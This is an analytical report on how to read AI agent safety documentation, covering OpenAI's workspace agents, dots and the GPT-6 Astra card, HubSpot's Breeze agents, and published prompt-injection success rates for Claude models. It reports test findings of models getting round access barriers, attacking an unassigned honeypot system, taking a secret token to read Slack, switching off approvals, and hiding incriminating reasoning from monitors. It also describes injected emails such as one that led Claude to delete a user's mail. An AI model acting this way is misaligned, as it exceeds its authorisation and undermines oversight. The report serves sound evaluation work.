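Many companies write no code and let staff use an agent that a provider hosts. For example, employees can build OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT and share them with colleagues, who can use them there or in Slack. Some of these agents run unattended on a schedule.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) tells administrators that write actions, which change something in another system, need a person's approval by default. But the employee who builds an agent can change this, so a buyer who reads only about the default could easily overestimate how much human review a particular agent gets.

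OpenAI isn't consistent about how firm the approval requirement is. Its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that ChatGPT requires confirmation before it changes anything in an outside system. Two pages later, it lists four settings for administrators, ranging from confirmation before every read and write to broader use of apps, subject only to OpenAI's general protections. Administrators may be able to relax the requirement, or it may apply even under the loosest setting. Until OpenAI clarifies this, an outsider should assume that some companies' agents change outside systems without confirmation.

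Permissions can also grow after an administrator has reviewed them. When an administrator enables all of an app's read and write actions, ChatGPT also selects a setting that enables any actions the app's maker adds later. An app that could only look up orders and add notes when it was reviewed might later be able to issue refunds, without the administrator approving the change. Administrators can avoid this by requiring a review of new actions.

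OpenAI uses the term "parameter constraints" for fixed limits on what an agent can send to a tool. These limits are probably the strongest control in these documents because they don't depend on the model's judgement. In OpenAI's example, an administrator restricts an email tool to addresses in the company's own domain. This would stop a hijacked agent from forwarding mail to an outside attacker. It wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter sent to the chief executive in OpenAI's Atlas test if the chief executive's address was in the same domain.

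The data an agent can reach depends partly on whose login it uses. In ChatGPT, a workspace agent can use the login of the person who asks. In Slack, it generally uses a shared connection or one the builder set up, because Slack can't pause a task while each user signs in. Employees who have no access to the billing system might therefore see its contents by asking the agent in a Slack channel. OpenAI lets administrators decide who may publish agents with shared connections, and a careful company would give that permission to few people.

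Data can also leave OpenAI's systems when companies connect ChatGPT to custom MCP apps, which OpenAI does not vet. OpenAI tells customers to treat anything they send to such an app as shared with an outside party, even if their contract keeps data in a particular region. OpenAI does keep passwords and access tokens out of the model's input, so a prompt injection is less likely to extract them than in the computer use setup described above.

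Logs matter most after something has gone wrong, and they have improved considerably. OpenAI left ChatGPT agent, the predecessor of its current browser agent, off by default in Enterprise workspaces and gave administrators compliance logs, which companies use for audits and investigations. Those logs contained conversations but not the agent's individual actions, such as using the virtual computer or sending requests to apps. If the agent had emailed a confidential file to the wrong client, an investigator could have read the employee's request and the agent's replies in the logs. To find the steps in between, the investigator would have needed other sources, such as the mailbox or the screenshots in the employee's chat history.

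OpenAI gives administrators the full configuration of every workspace agent, a record of each change to it and a trace of every run. The logs of connected apps include the request ChatGPT sent and the response it received, so an investigator could see which order number the refund agent looked up and what the billing system returned.

OpenAI keeps these log files for only 30 days and doesn't recreate older ones for companies that start exporting late. If a customer disputes a refund after six weeks, the shop will have the app logs only if it was already downloading them. OpenAI aims for 99 percent of events to appear within half an hour, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to stop a payment. It advises administrators to agree on review, rollback and incident response before widely deploying agents that can write to external systems, but outsiders can't see whether a given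 company has done so.

### When several companies share one agent

The shop might instead buy its agent from a software company that uses another company's model. HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, offers a range called Breeze Agents. According to its *Breeze Agents* page, one of them resolves customer support tickets automatically. Staufer and colleagues used Breeze as a case study in the AI Agent Index, which describes products as of the end of 2025.

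At that time, Breeze ran only on OpenAI's models, and the platform chose among them automatically. HubSpot wrote the basic prompts, and each business that deployed an agent filled in the blanks, decided whether actions needed approval and chose the events that would trigger the agent. HubSpot's *Agent tools reference (BETA)* explains how outside developers can create additional tools for HubSpot's agents.

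HubSpot required approval by default when a business created a Breeze agent, but an automatically triggered agent could work in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues therefore gave deployed Breeze agents the highest of their five autonomy levels, at which people only observe. They also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent once it was running. In HubSpot's favour, they noted that the agents mainly worked with a business's internal databases and tools, which limited the effects outside the company. This is less reassuring for a support agent, because it receives messages from outside and an attacker would want the internal records.

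Most of HubSpot's published evidence concerns general security. Staufer and colleagues found compliance certificates and a mention of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but no methods or results. HubSpot's own page lists a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and two security checklists from OWASP, a non-profit organisation. The list shows buyers which risks HubSpot says it considers, but not how often a Breeze agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's email.

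If a Breeze agent sent a customer somebody else's order history, any of three companies could have caused the error. OpenAI's model might have misread the request, HubSpot's prompt might have been ambiguous, or the business using the agent might have let it reply without approval. According to Staufer and colleagues, neither the platform nor the business fully controls or can see what the other contributes. HubSpot can't foresee every use of its product, and its customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. The researchers warn that no single company may be clearly accountable, and that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers.

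It would be sensible to hold each company responsible for what only it can change or test. OpenAI can measure how well its model resists hidden instructions. HubSpot can test that model with its own prompts and tools, at least in the standard configurations, so it is the best source for an agent-specific evaluation. The business is responsible for the data it connects, the triggers it sets and the approvals it removes. To do their parts, HubSpot would need to know when OpenAI changes the model, and the business would need to know what HubSpot tested.

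Platforms have a good reason to leave many settings to their customers, because businesses, like individual users, know their own systems better than the provider does. The same tool might merge duplicate contacts overnight in one company and change patients' records in another. Requiring someone to approve every action would make the overnight job pointless, but letting the tool change patients' records without approval could be dangerous. OpenAI presents its confirmation settings as a way for organisations to match an agent's independence to their own tolerance for risk.

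But this flexibility makes it hard to assess any particular agent. An outsider can use the public documents to work out the safest and riskiest configurations a platform allows, but not which one a business has chosen. For workspace agents, OpenAI gives administrators access to configuration records that show this, and a large client could ask the business for a copy as a condition of a contract. An ordinary customer who emails a shop has no such leverage and may not know that an agent is reading the message. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally also leave it to the company deploying an agent to tell people that they are dealing with one.

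## Finding and reading the system card that covers an agent

System cards contain most of the measurements missing from user guides and developer references. The right card can be hard to find, because a card may cover a model, a product or both, and its title may name a model that the product's customers have never heard of.

OpenAI has documented its agents in three ways. Operator first had a product card. Four months later, OpenAI changed the model and put the new results in an addendum to another card, which left the product card partly outdated. ChatGPT agent had its own card in July 2025, which covered both a product and a model. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent as a new model in the same family as o3, but also added safeguards for the product's wider audience and for its terminal, which had limited network access.

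Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, have no system card of their own. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents for every kind of task. Their safety tests are in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that powers them. OpenAI published that card on 3 September and added the appendix on the day dots launched. A customer who looked for a card with "dots" in its title could easily conclude that nobody had tested the product.

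It helps to find out which model a product uses, then open that model's system card and search for the product's name. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a section on agentic safety. Someone assessing Claude in Chrome needs to know which Claude model it uses before looking up any results.

Even the right card can be out of date. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December and let dots sign in to websites with saved logins. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. The appendix, as it stood on 20 October, describes no test of this. The model that dots run on may also change. By November, OpenAI listed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on its website, but the appendix covers only dots that run on GPT-6 Astra.

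Old cards can also look current. OpenAI has labeled its post *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) as outdated, but in November the web page for the agent's system card had no such label.

### What the dots appendix tests

A dot has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, follows up by text message, email and Slack, and often delegates parts of the job to other agents, called subagents. A new setting, the time budget, guides how long it works. The main question for the appendix is therefore whether an agent that works for a long time, often with nobody watching, behaves worse than the same model in a short session.

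OpenAI answers with three kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse because they appear side by side.

| Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Tests in the dots harness | Malicious emails, mistakes in office work, changed permissions, long chains of tasks, misleading notifications, messages from other agents |
| Tests of GPT-6 Astra with a simulated time budget | Obeying warnings, honesty about broken tools, temptations planted in hacking tasks, evading monitors |
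| Results taken over from the model | Ratings for dangerous capabilities, safety training, most tests of resistance to jailbreaks |

OpenAI simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year by giving the model a deadline and a clock tool that let it check the time and wait. In one test, the model was supposed to respect a barrier such as an access-denied error. It looked for a way round in 17.2 percent of runs with four minutes and in 15.0 percent with a year. OpenAI concludes that the time budget makes no meaningful difference here. But it cautions that the one-year setting is unusual and that the model spent less simulated time on those tasks, so the lower figure may reflect less effort rather than better behaviour.

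In the most informative test in the appendix, OpenAI gave dots an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user explicitly saying so, so the dot had to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. No run ended in a severe breach, but the share of runs with a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6 percent with five intervening tasks to 19.7 percent with ten.

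If each task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6 percent over seven tasks would rise to about 14 percent over twelve. The observed rate was higher, which suggests that dots may get worse at keeping tasks apart as the chain grows. OpenAI gives no sample size in the text, so the difference could also be due to chance. Giving the model an explicit reasoning budget improved the result for the longer chains. A dot that looks after an inbox for a month will handle far more than twelve tasks, and the appendix has no results for chains of that length.

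Dots did better when the change was explicit. In 49 episodes, OpenAI altered the environment partway through a task, for example by revoking a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. With only 17 episodes, that perfect result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 percent. In another test, OpenAI sent dots misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions. It found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2 percent.

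In these tests, "misaligned" means that the agent acted outside what its user intended or authorised, even if there was no attacker and the model had no bad motive.

The same model can behave differently in different harnesses. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board, which contained messages encouraging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. In the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the model engaged with the board in 27 percent of runs, though it never followed the improper instructions. It never engaged with the board in the dots harness, probably because OpenAI's instructions for dots restrict contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it.

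None of the automated email attacks on dots succeeded. OpenAI also had people attack dots in realistic workplaces, posing as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents. Their attempts to send data from a company address to an outside one all failed. But OpenAI writes that early testing identified "opportunities to strengthen" how dots handle sensitive disclosures and ask for confirmation, which presumably means that some attacks worked. The company changed its instructions on when dots should ask, then retested selected scenarios.

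OpenAI considered the vulnerabilities that remained at launch acceptable because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several channels. This argument is reasonable, but some users will give very permissive instructions to an agent that is supposed to work alone. The appendix contains no success rate for the human testers' attacks.

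### The appendix beside OpenAI's explanation for users

On launch day OpenAI also published *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), an explanation for general readers. It covers a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules that let users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act.

The appendix has evidence for some of these protections. The separate check appears to be Auto-review, in which a second model examines some proposed actions and blocks the unsafe ones. To test it, OpenAI took records of work done by its employees' own dots and had GPT-6 Astra edit them so that an action became unauthorised, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. There were 30 such cases in each of six categories, including data disclosure, financial commitments and unauthorised communication. OpenAI also replayed 5,000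 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer blocked ordinary work. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every violation but also prevent all legitimate work.

Auto-review generally performed well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action, which is probably common in email. For example, a user who writes "sort this out with the landlord" may or may not have agreed to a rent increase.

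The appendix has no separate results for the protected workspace or the sign-ins. It also has no test of Custom Rules as a feature, although the human testers did try telling a dot never to ask for permission. Readers therefore can't assume that OpenAI has published a measurement for each protection described in the user explanation.

OpenAI's launch post is also more reassuring than the card. In a heading in the post, OpenAI tells users that they are always in control. In the card, it acknowledges that its monitoring for misaligned behaviour may miss problems and that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action before it happens, so it might pause a dot only after an email has been sent.

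### The GPT-6 Astra card from front to back

The card for the underlying model is very long. It opens with a seven-point safety overview covering hacking ability, resistance to manipulation, alignment, monitoring, behaviour in workplaces and responses to dangerous requests. OpenAI uses one of the points to report that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because its written reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information and the model has more control over what it writes there.

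OpenAI also published the summary as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026). The release-day version ends its point about alignment with the finding that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. By October, the same point in the full card included another sentence, which anyone reading only the short page would have missed. It directs readers to the limits of the tests, including the possibility that the model recognises when it is being tested.

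For someone whose agent can use their email, the most relevant results come from simulated workplaces with email, messaging, browsing and sales software. OpenAI designed the tasks to make mistakes easy, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to complete each one. It ran them with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions that tell the model when to stop and get approval. OpenAI's products include this policy by default.

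| Share of runs with the outcome, in percent | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised outside communication | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive actions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

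Some rates for single categories exceed the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one only over the tasks where that outcome was possible.

The policy cut the older model's misaligned outcomes by more than half. The newer model makes far fewer mistakes even without the policy, so adding it helps little. The newer model disclosed data more often with the policy than without it. The difference is tiny and may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every added safeguard improves every measure.

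The alignment section has narrower tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In the test with warnings and access errors, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a workaround in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI also built a test around a honeypot, a tempting target outside the model's assignment. The model had to solve hacking puzzles so hard that it would nearly always fail, but it could get an answer more easily through a neighbouring system it had not been assigned. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that two planted systems in very difficult hacking exercises provide limited evidence about other tasks.

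The broadest alignment test is closer to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from employees who had worked with Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

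Astra received 34 flags at grade 3, about one in every 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. The card includes examples, which show what can go wrong better than the rate does. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to set up an hourly helper for code checks, it enabled every available action across the helper's connections and turned off approval for individual actions. In both cases, Astra was pursuing its assigned task, but with access that nobody had agreed to.

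OpenAI presents this result mainly as evidence about its own internal use, since its programmers aren't typical customers. The simulation was also imperfect. When a judge model was asked to pick the original over Astra's simulated version, it chose the simulation 42.6 percent of the time; 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Although most kinds of misbehaviour declined, searches for login credentials were flagged more often. That increase might matter more than the overall improvement to someone about to give a dot access to saved logins.

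### What "without safeguards" means

OpenAI ran many of these tests with some protections removed, and Anthropic does the same, although customers aren't supposed to receive the model in that state. If Anthropic had published only the result with safeguards for Claude Opus 5, readers couldn't have told whether the model had resisted the attacks or the classifier had stopped them. If the model resists attacks poorly, customers depend entirely on the classifier, and little will stop an attacker who gets past it.

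Providers also put the same model into many products. OpenAI uses GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT, Codex and dots, and sells developers access to the model for use in harnesses they write themselves. A test of the bare model is relevant to all of these products, but results obtained with one product's safeguards may not apply to another.

The phrase can refer to different missing protections. For its tests with challenging requests, OpenAI removed the system-level safeguards around the model. For its deception tests, it left out the standard instructions against deception that all its own products include. The workplace tests lacked the confirmation policy, and the honeypot test lacked the protections against hacking. Readers need to check which protection was missing and whether the product has it.

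The test cases are usually unrepresentative as well. OpenAI built its sets of challenging conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates don't reflect average use. Astra's 19 percent rate of getting round warnings doesn't mean that a dot will ignore one warning in five, because the test used selected situations, mostly with low stakes, and many of the controls missing from the test would plausibly have stopped the model.

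A model may also fail more often in a product than in a test without safeguards, because the product may expose it to conditions that the test lacked, such as months of stored messages, a badly configured connection or a chain of thirty tasks. Results without safeguards are more useful for comparing models on the same test than for predicting how often a product will fail.

For some agents, though, people get something close to the bare model. The online shop that builds its own refund agent must write its own rules about when the agent should ask for approval. If it writes none, the columns without the policy describe its agent better than the columns with it.

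OpenAI's monitoring also depends on how a developer connects to the model. In ChatGPT, Codex and the newer Responses interface, a monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Astra in the older Chat Completions interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. For some Responses requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the separate steps or stop the agent automatically. Two shops could therefore both truthfully advertise an agent "powered by GPT-6 Astra" even if only one has a monitor that can interrupt a bad refund.

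### How safety thresholds shape a card

Much of the GPT-6 Astra card has little to do with email because OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, determines which dangerous capabilities the company must assess. The card covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). For each, OpenAI considers whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold.

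In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI can't test these outcomes directly, so it uses laboratory questions as a substitute and compares the model with human experts.

The way a test is scored can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. In one test with 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the threshold was 80 percent. GPT-6 Astra answered 63.3 percent correctly, but it refused many questions, and OpenAI counted every refusal as correct in case the model could have answered correctly. That raised the score to 90 percent. The adjustment makes sense for a cautious estimate of capability, but comparing one provider's adjusted score with another's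 unadjusted score would not show which model was more dangerous.

Astra exceeded the threshold in three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also tested for the Critical level, using a "helpful-only" version of the model in areas where the released version would refuse. The card therefore also includes results for a version of Astra that customers can't use.

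The classification also determines which safeguards a card has to describe. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, a model at this level can, without human direction, find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and develop attacks that use them. The framework requires safeguards at this level even when OpenAI uses the model internally. The card therefore has a section on internal use, which describes encryption of the model's files, monitoring that can alert staff, and alignment tests that a model must undergo before employees can use it.

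In September OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same card. They are High in cybersecurity but not Critical, so OpenAI gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models rather than Astra's. It skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High biology test. The card therefore covers both dots and products that run on GPT-6 Sol, but those products don't have all the same protections as dots.

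None of these thresholds covers ordinary mistakes such as sending an email to the wrong person. The framework assessment for dots is a few sentences that repeat the model's ratings. OpenAI publishes rates for ordinary mistakes but no pass mark, so readers can see that 3.0 percent is better than 8.0 percent but not what rate would have delayed the release.

Outsiders also see only part of the reasoning behind the decision to release. OpenAI says the card's account of safeguards is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI's safety advisers and leadership relied on the internal report. For readers who want an overall judgement, Anthropic's equivalent is its Risk Report of August 2026, which it published with redactions.

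### How a card changes after release

The GPT-6 Astra system card has a change log, unlike the help pages for Claude in Chrome. By 20 October, OpenAI had recorded six changes on three dates, all within four weeks of release.

On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its explanation of the alignment tests' limits, cautioning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Journalists who covered the launch had worked from the earlier version, which had fewer warnings. OpenAI also rewrote the section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers.

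On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Astra's score on the version for clinicians is now 64.7, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card no longer contains the old values, and the log doesn't show whether the correction raised or lowered them. A reader would need a copy of the card from before that date to see how much the scores changed. HealthBench has little to do with agents, but the same kind of error could affect any test in the card.

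The third change, also made on 22 September, is easier to miss. In an appendix, OpenAI reported results for slightly updated versions of five alignment tests, but it left the original figures in the main text, so the card now has two figures for some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refusal from Auto-review in 5 percent of runs according to the main text and 7.3 percent according to the appendix. For the honeypot test, the rates are 55.4 and 59.6 percent respectively.

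The gap is much larger for a test of whether the model admits that its search tool is unavailable. In the main text, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. In the dots appendix, Sol's failure rate is 77.8 percent and Astra's is 1.6 percent, a ratio of nearly fifty. The updated test is the most likely explanation, but OpenAI doesn't comment on the difference. A reader could accurately cite either ratio from the card, though the second makes Astra look better.

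OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from its launch figures. It is therefore safest to compare two models within a single table and to record the date of access.

### Tracing one claim

An article might say that dots cause serious problems less than 1 percent of the time. That figure comes from the dots appendix, where OpenAI reports a 0.84 percent rate of severe misalignment in realistic work environments. Seven checks help show what the rate means.

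| What to check | What the card provides for the 0.84 percent figure |
|---|---|
| Product version | Dots as launched on 29 September 2026, running on GPT-6 Astra, before the December change to logins |
| Harness | The dots harness, which gives the confirmation policy higher priority than the Codex harness does |
| Safeguards on or off | A confirmation policy written for dots was on. OpenAI doesn't specify whether Auto-review and monitoring were active |
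| Test set | A harder version of the workplace tests, limited to cases more likely to go wrong and adapted from tests for ChatGPT Work. The text gives no number of tasks |
| Scorer | Not identified for this test |
| Result | 0.84 percent of runs with severe misalignment, slightly below the rate for the same model in the Codex harness |
| Stated limits | The rates don't necessarily represent ordinary use |

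The rate for dots isn't directly comparable with Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes, which the main text gives as 3.0 percent with the confirmation policy. The 3.0 percent includes outcomes of any severity and comes from an easier set of tasks, so it doesn't show that dots are more than three times as safe as the model in its usual setting. The comparison with the Codex harness is fairer because both runs used the harder tasks, but the two harnesses had different confirmation policies. The small advantage for dots could come from the policy, the priority it received or chance.

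Stated accurately, the claim is that dots with their launch-day confirmation policy caused severe problems in 0.84 percent of runs on difficult workplace tasks that OpenAI selected. This is fairly encouraging, because the tasks were harder than average. But a user can't work out from this figure how often a dot will do serious damage in an ordinary inbox without knowing how often such difficult situations come up in real email, and the card has no figure for that.

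## Comparing published prompt-injection results

Anthropic has published attack success rates of both 1.4 percent and 16.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser with the safeguards of November 2025. Both are probably accurate, because they come from different tests. A reader has to know how providers counted before comparing any two of their prompt-injection results.

### How providers count attacks

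Most tests consist of scenarios, each with a task for the agent, a place where the attacker can hide text, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to forward private emails. The attacker usually gets several attempts at each scenario, so a provider can report either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. The two rates can be very different. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules. About 3.4 percent of the attempts worked, but every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat listed published attack success rates from 0 to 78.6 percent, depending on what the agent was operating and how many attempts the attacker had.

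Tests also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In one competition run by the security company Gray Swan, an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. If an agent sent an invoice to a criminal but mentioned it in its summary, the attack would not count. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) required human attackers to get the agent to complete the user's task as well as their own, while automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal.

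Whether the attacker can adapt probably matters most. A static test replays prewritten attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker watches what the agent does and revises the attack. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an extreme example from programming tasks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and it succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.68 percent of attempts. Gray Swan's stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts on the same scenarios. Probes that scan incoming content cut that to 18.21 percent, but the attacker still broke every scenario at least once in 200 attempts.

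Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the exact scenarios it was later scored on. The result therefore doesn't show that nine out of ten attacks on Opus 5 work. But the stronger attacker also reversed the models' ranking. The old attacker succeeded less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.1 (2.68 vs. 9.26 percent), while the new one succeeded more often on Opus 5 (90.93 vs. 56.87 percent).

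Some planted attacks never reach the model. For example, an agent looking for a flight may finish the job without opening the page that holds the hidden instruction. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 attacks, the agent encounters 500, and 50 succeed. The success rate is 5 percent of planted attacks or 10 percent of encountered attacks. The second rate is a better measure of how well the model resists, because it excludes attacks the model never encountered. Anthropic used encountered attacks as the denominator in November 2025 and again in its 2026 launch post for Claude in Chrome. For its latest browser test, it selected environments in which the model always encounters the attack.

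It can be hard to tell which safeguards were on during a test and which model answered. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a possible cyber or biology danger, some products pass the request to an older model to answer. In the older Shade test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the 9.26 percent rate is almost entirely a result for Opus 4.8. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

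Labels can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for several Claude models had let the model reason before acting. In tests where the agent operates a computer through the screen, Anthropic's published rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39 percent in July to 3.57 percent in September. The September tests also included answers from older models, but the rate with thinking fell over the same period, so the correction probably explains most of the rise.

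### Claude in Chrome from 23.6 percent to zero

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, which Anthropic ran for its August 2025 pilot. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without mitigations and 11.2 percent of the time with new ones. In one attack that succeeded without mitigations, an email that imitated an employer told the reader to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode, so they don't measure how much a user's approvals would have helped.

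By November, Anthropic was using an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the pilot's safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. It cautioned that a rate of 1 percent was still a meaningful risk.

The test then became too easy. According to Anthropic's launch post, no attack in its original evaluation succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and classifiers. Researchers call such a test saturated. If every new model gets a perfect score, they can't use the test to tell which model is better or whether a safeguard adds anything. Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who are paid to break systems.

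| Test | Model | Success rate without added safeguards, percent | Success rate with safeguards, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 test cases | Not named | 23.6 | 11.2 |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 2026, professional red-teamers' attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 16.7, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| 2026, professional red-teamers' attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 | 0, with current safeguards |

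Only the last two rows of this table come from the same test, so the table as a whole does not establish a history of progress with a setback in the middle. Those two rows do support a real improvement. In that test, the current safeguards also stopped every attack on Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and all but 0.3 percent of those on Fable 5.

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show very different benefits from safeguards. In November 2025 the improved safeguards seemed to stop more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the professionals' attacks, the best safeguards of that time stopped about a twentieth. Anthropic also changed the grader and let the model think before acting, so the two tests differ in more than the attacks. But the new grader produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the measured attack success rate. The most likely explanation is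 that the old probes detected the kinds of attack Anthropic already knew about and missed most of the others.

The current zero could prove just as fragile. According to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models, so the attacks were not revised to get past the latest model and its safeguards. The Decoder reported in its headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, although the article noted that the zero holds only with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with the classifier that checks actions. A safer claim is that Anthropic has stopped the attacks in its current test, as it had done once before.

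### What "less than 0.08%" can mean

This autumn, Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome listed a success rate of less than 0.08 percent for attacks on Opus 4.8 in internal testing. It didn't identify the test or give the number of attempts.

The figure most likely comes from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes a browser test with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. With auto mode on, one of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. That is 0.078 percent, which fits both the card's rounded figure of 0.08 percent and the help page's "less than" wording.

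However, the help page's description doesn't quite fit the July test, which used professional red-teamers' attacks. The page refers to testing that "combines known effective attack techniques", which is close to how Anthropic described the automated attacker of November 2025. Perhaps Anthropic updated the number and left the old description in place, or perhaps the figure comes from an unpublished run of the retired test. Users can't tell which, and the difference matters because the old test had become so easy.

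Even if the July test is the source, a single success is weak evidence for such a precise figure. One success in 1,290 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.002 to 0.43 percent. In May, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8 with safeguards and thinking on, according to VentureBeat. The safeguards may well have improved by July. Without them, the rate for the same model was 31.5 percent, so anyone relying on the help page's number is relying almost entirely on the safeguards.

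### The arithmetic of repeated attempts and small samples

Attackers can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds in 0.21 percent of attempts has about a 3 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, 19 percent in 100 and 88 percent in 1,000.

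In published tests, repeated attempts have succeeded less often than the formula predicts, as the next table shows. The first two rows give Claude Opus 4.5's results on ART, an older Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The third row uses Gray Swan's newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and the last uses Anthropic's September browser test with the safeguards off.

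| Model and test | One attempt, percent | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula, percent | Reported, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser test | 2.09 | 10 | 19 | 6.4 |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If attacks always succeed in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the success rate per attempt is 10 percent. The formula predicts that after 100 attempts per scenario, attackers will have broken practically all ten, but they will still have broken only one. Opus 5's result in the browser test is somewhat similar, since all 23 successes in 1,100 attempts occurred in seven of the 110 environments.

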